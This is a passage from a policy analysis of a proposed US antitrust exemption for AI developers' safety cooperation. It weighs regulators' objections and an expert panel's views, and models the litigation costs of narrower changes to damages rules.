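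Congress had not agreed on a final defence bill when it returned after the November elections, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators could still add the exemption. If they don't, and the separate bills don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

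### The case against an exemption

Senior antitrust officials of both parties doubt that AI companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that established companies could use both to keep competitors out. Large developers might, for example, agree to delay any model until it had passed a test that a new company could not afford. The 2026 bill would make them prove that safety was their only substantial purpose, but an expensive test can exclude competitors even if that is true.

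Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that they already have legal room for genuine cooperation on safety and security "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. In her view, the government should act against a company that releases an unsafe model, which would give each developer its own reason to be careful.

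Kanter is probably right about most exchanges of technical warnings. But no current or former official can promise that a private plaintiff or a state will agree, and companies say they fear, in part, the cost of defending a lawful exchange. His argument also does not help a developer that wants to hold back a model only if its rivals do the same. He and Ferguson would probably reply that the law is supposed to deter such agreements.

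*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, went further and called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". It also offered a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. OpenAI's statement that it needed no exemption before starting work gives this suspicion some support, since companies that can already talk may want protection for something more. But a company planning a disguised cartel would gain little from a bill that made it notify prosecutors beforehand and prove its motives in court.

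In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published short, anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One conceded that the lack of an exemption "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk" but saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". This expert thought a standards organisation might be enough, but participating companies would still be exposed to treble damages, because the 1984 Act, as amended, mainly protects the organisation.

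Another expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. A third worried that if agencies could excuse harm to competition on grounds of safety, they would soon be asked to excuse it for other social goals. This expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. That flexibility is a drawback for a company considering a five-year commitment, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed.

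These answers are opinions, and the experts did not estimate how much useful cooperation the law prevents. The concession is still useful because it separates two claims that people often confuse: antitrust law may discourage some lawful cooperation, and an exemption may still do more harm than good.

### Narrower changes to the remedies

Congress could reduce the cost of a lawsuit without declaring any new conduct lawful. It could limit damages to actual loss, as it did for joint research, or make each company responsible only for its own share of the damages. It could also let a winning defendant recover its legal costs, which lower damages would not reduce.

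The next table applies these changes to the five developers. It assumes that a developer that wins recovers all $30 million of its defence costs, and that the settlement figure stays the same.

| Change | Expected cost if probably lawful | Expected cost if probably unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48.6 million | $227.3 million |
| Winner recovers its legal costs | $44.5 million | $226.5 million |
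| Legal costs, and actual loss only | $19.5 million | $76.5 million |
| Legal costs, and each developer owes only its own fifth | $17.0 million | $61.5 million |
| All three changes | $12.0 million | $31.5 million |

Recovering legal costs makes little difference on its own, but combined with either of the other changes, it brings the cost of the probably lawful agreement below the developer's $20 million gain. The probably unlawful agreement remains too expensive in every row, which is an advantage over a badly drafted exemption.

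A developer would rarely recover $30 million from someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot. Congress would have to make the plaintiffs' lawyers or their financial backers pay, which would deter good cases as well as bad ones. A small testing organisation would also need money for its defence long before it could recover any.

Congress could combine the two approaches. A company that gave notice under the 2026 bill, but could not prove that safety was its exclusive purpose, might owe actual damages for its own share of the harm instead of treble damages for the harm done by the whole group. If one careless email defeated its proof, the company would then owe much less. Enforcers would object that this reduces damages for companies that have just failed to prove their good faith, so Congress might limit the reduction to companies whose conduct matched their notice.

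Lower damages would probably matter less to the Forum's members than a clear answer about what they may discuss. If their lawyers believe that agreeing on how to counter distillation could be an unlawful boycott, they will advise against it even if plaintiffs could recover only single damages.
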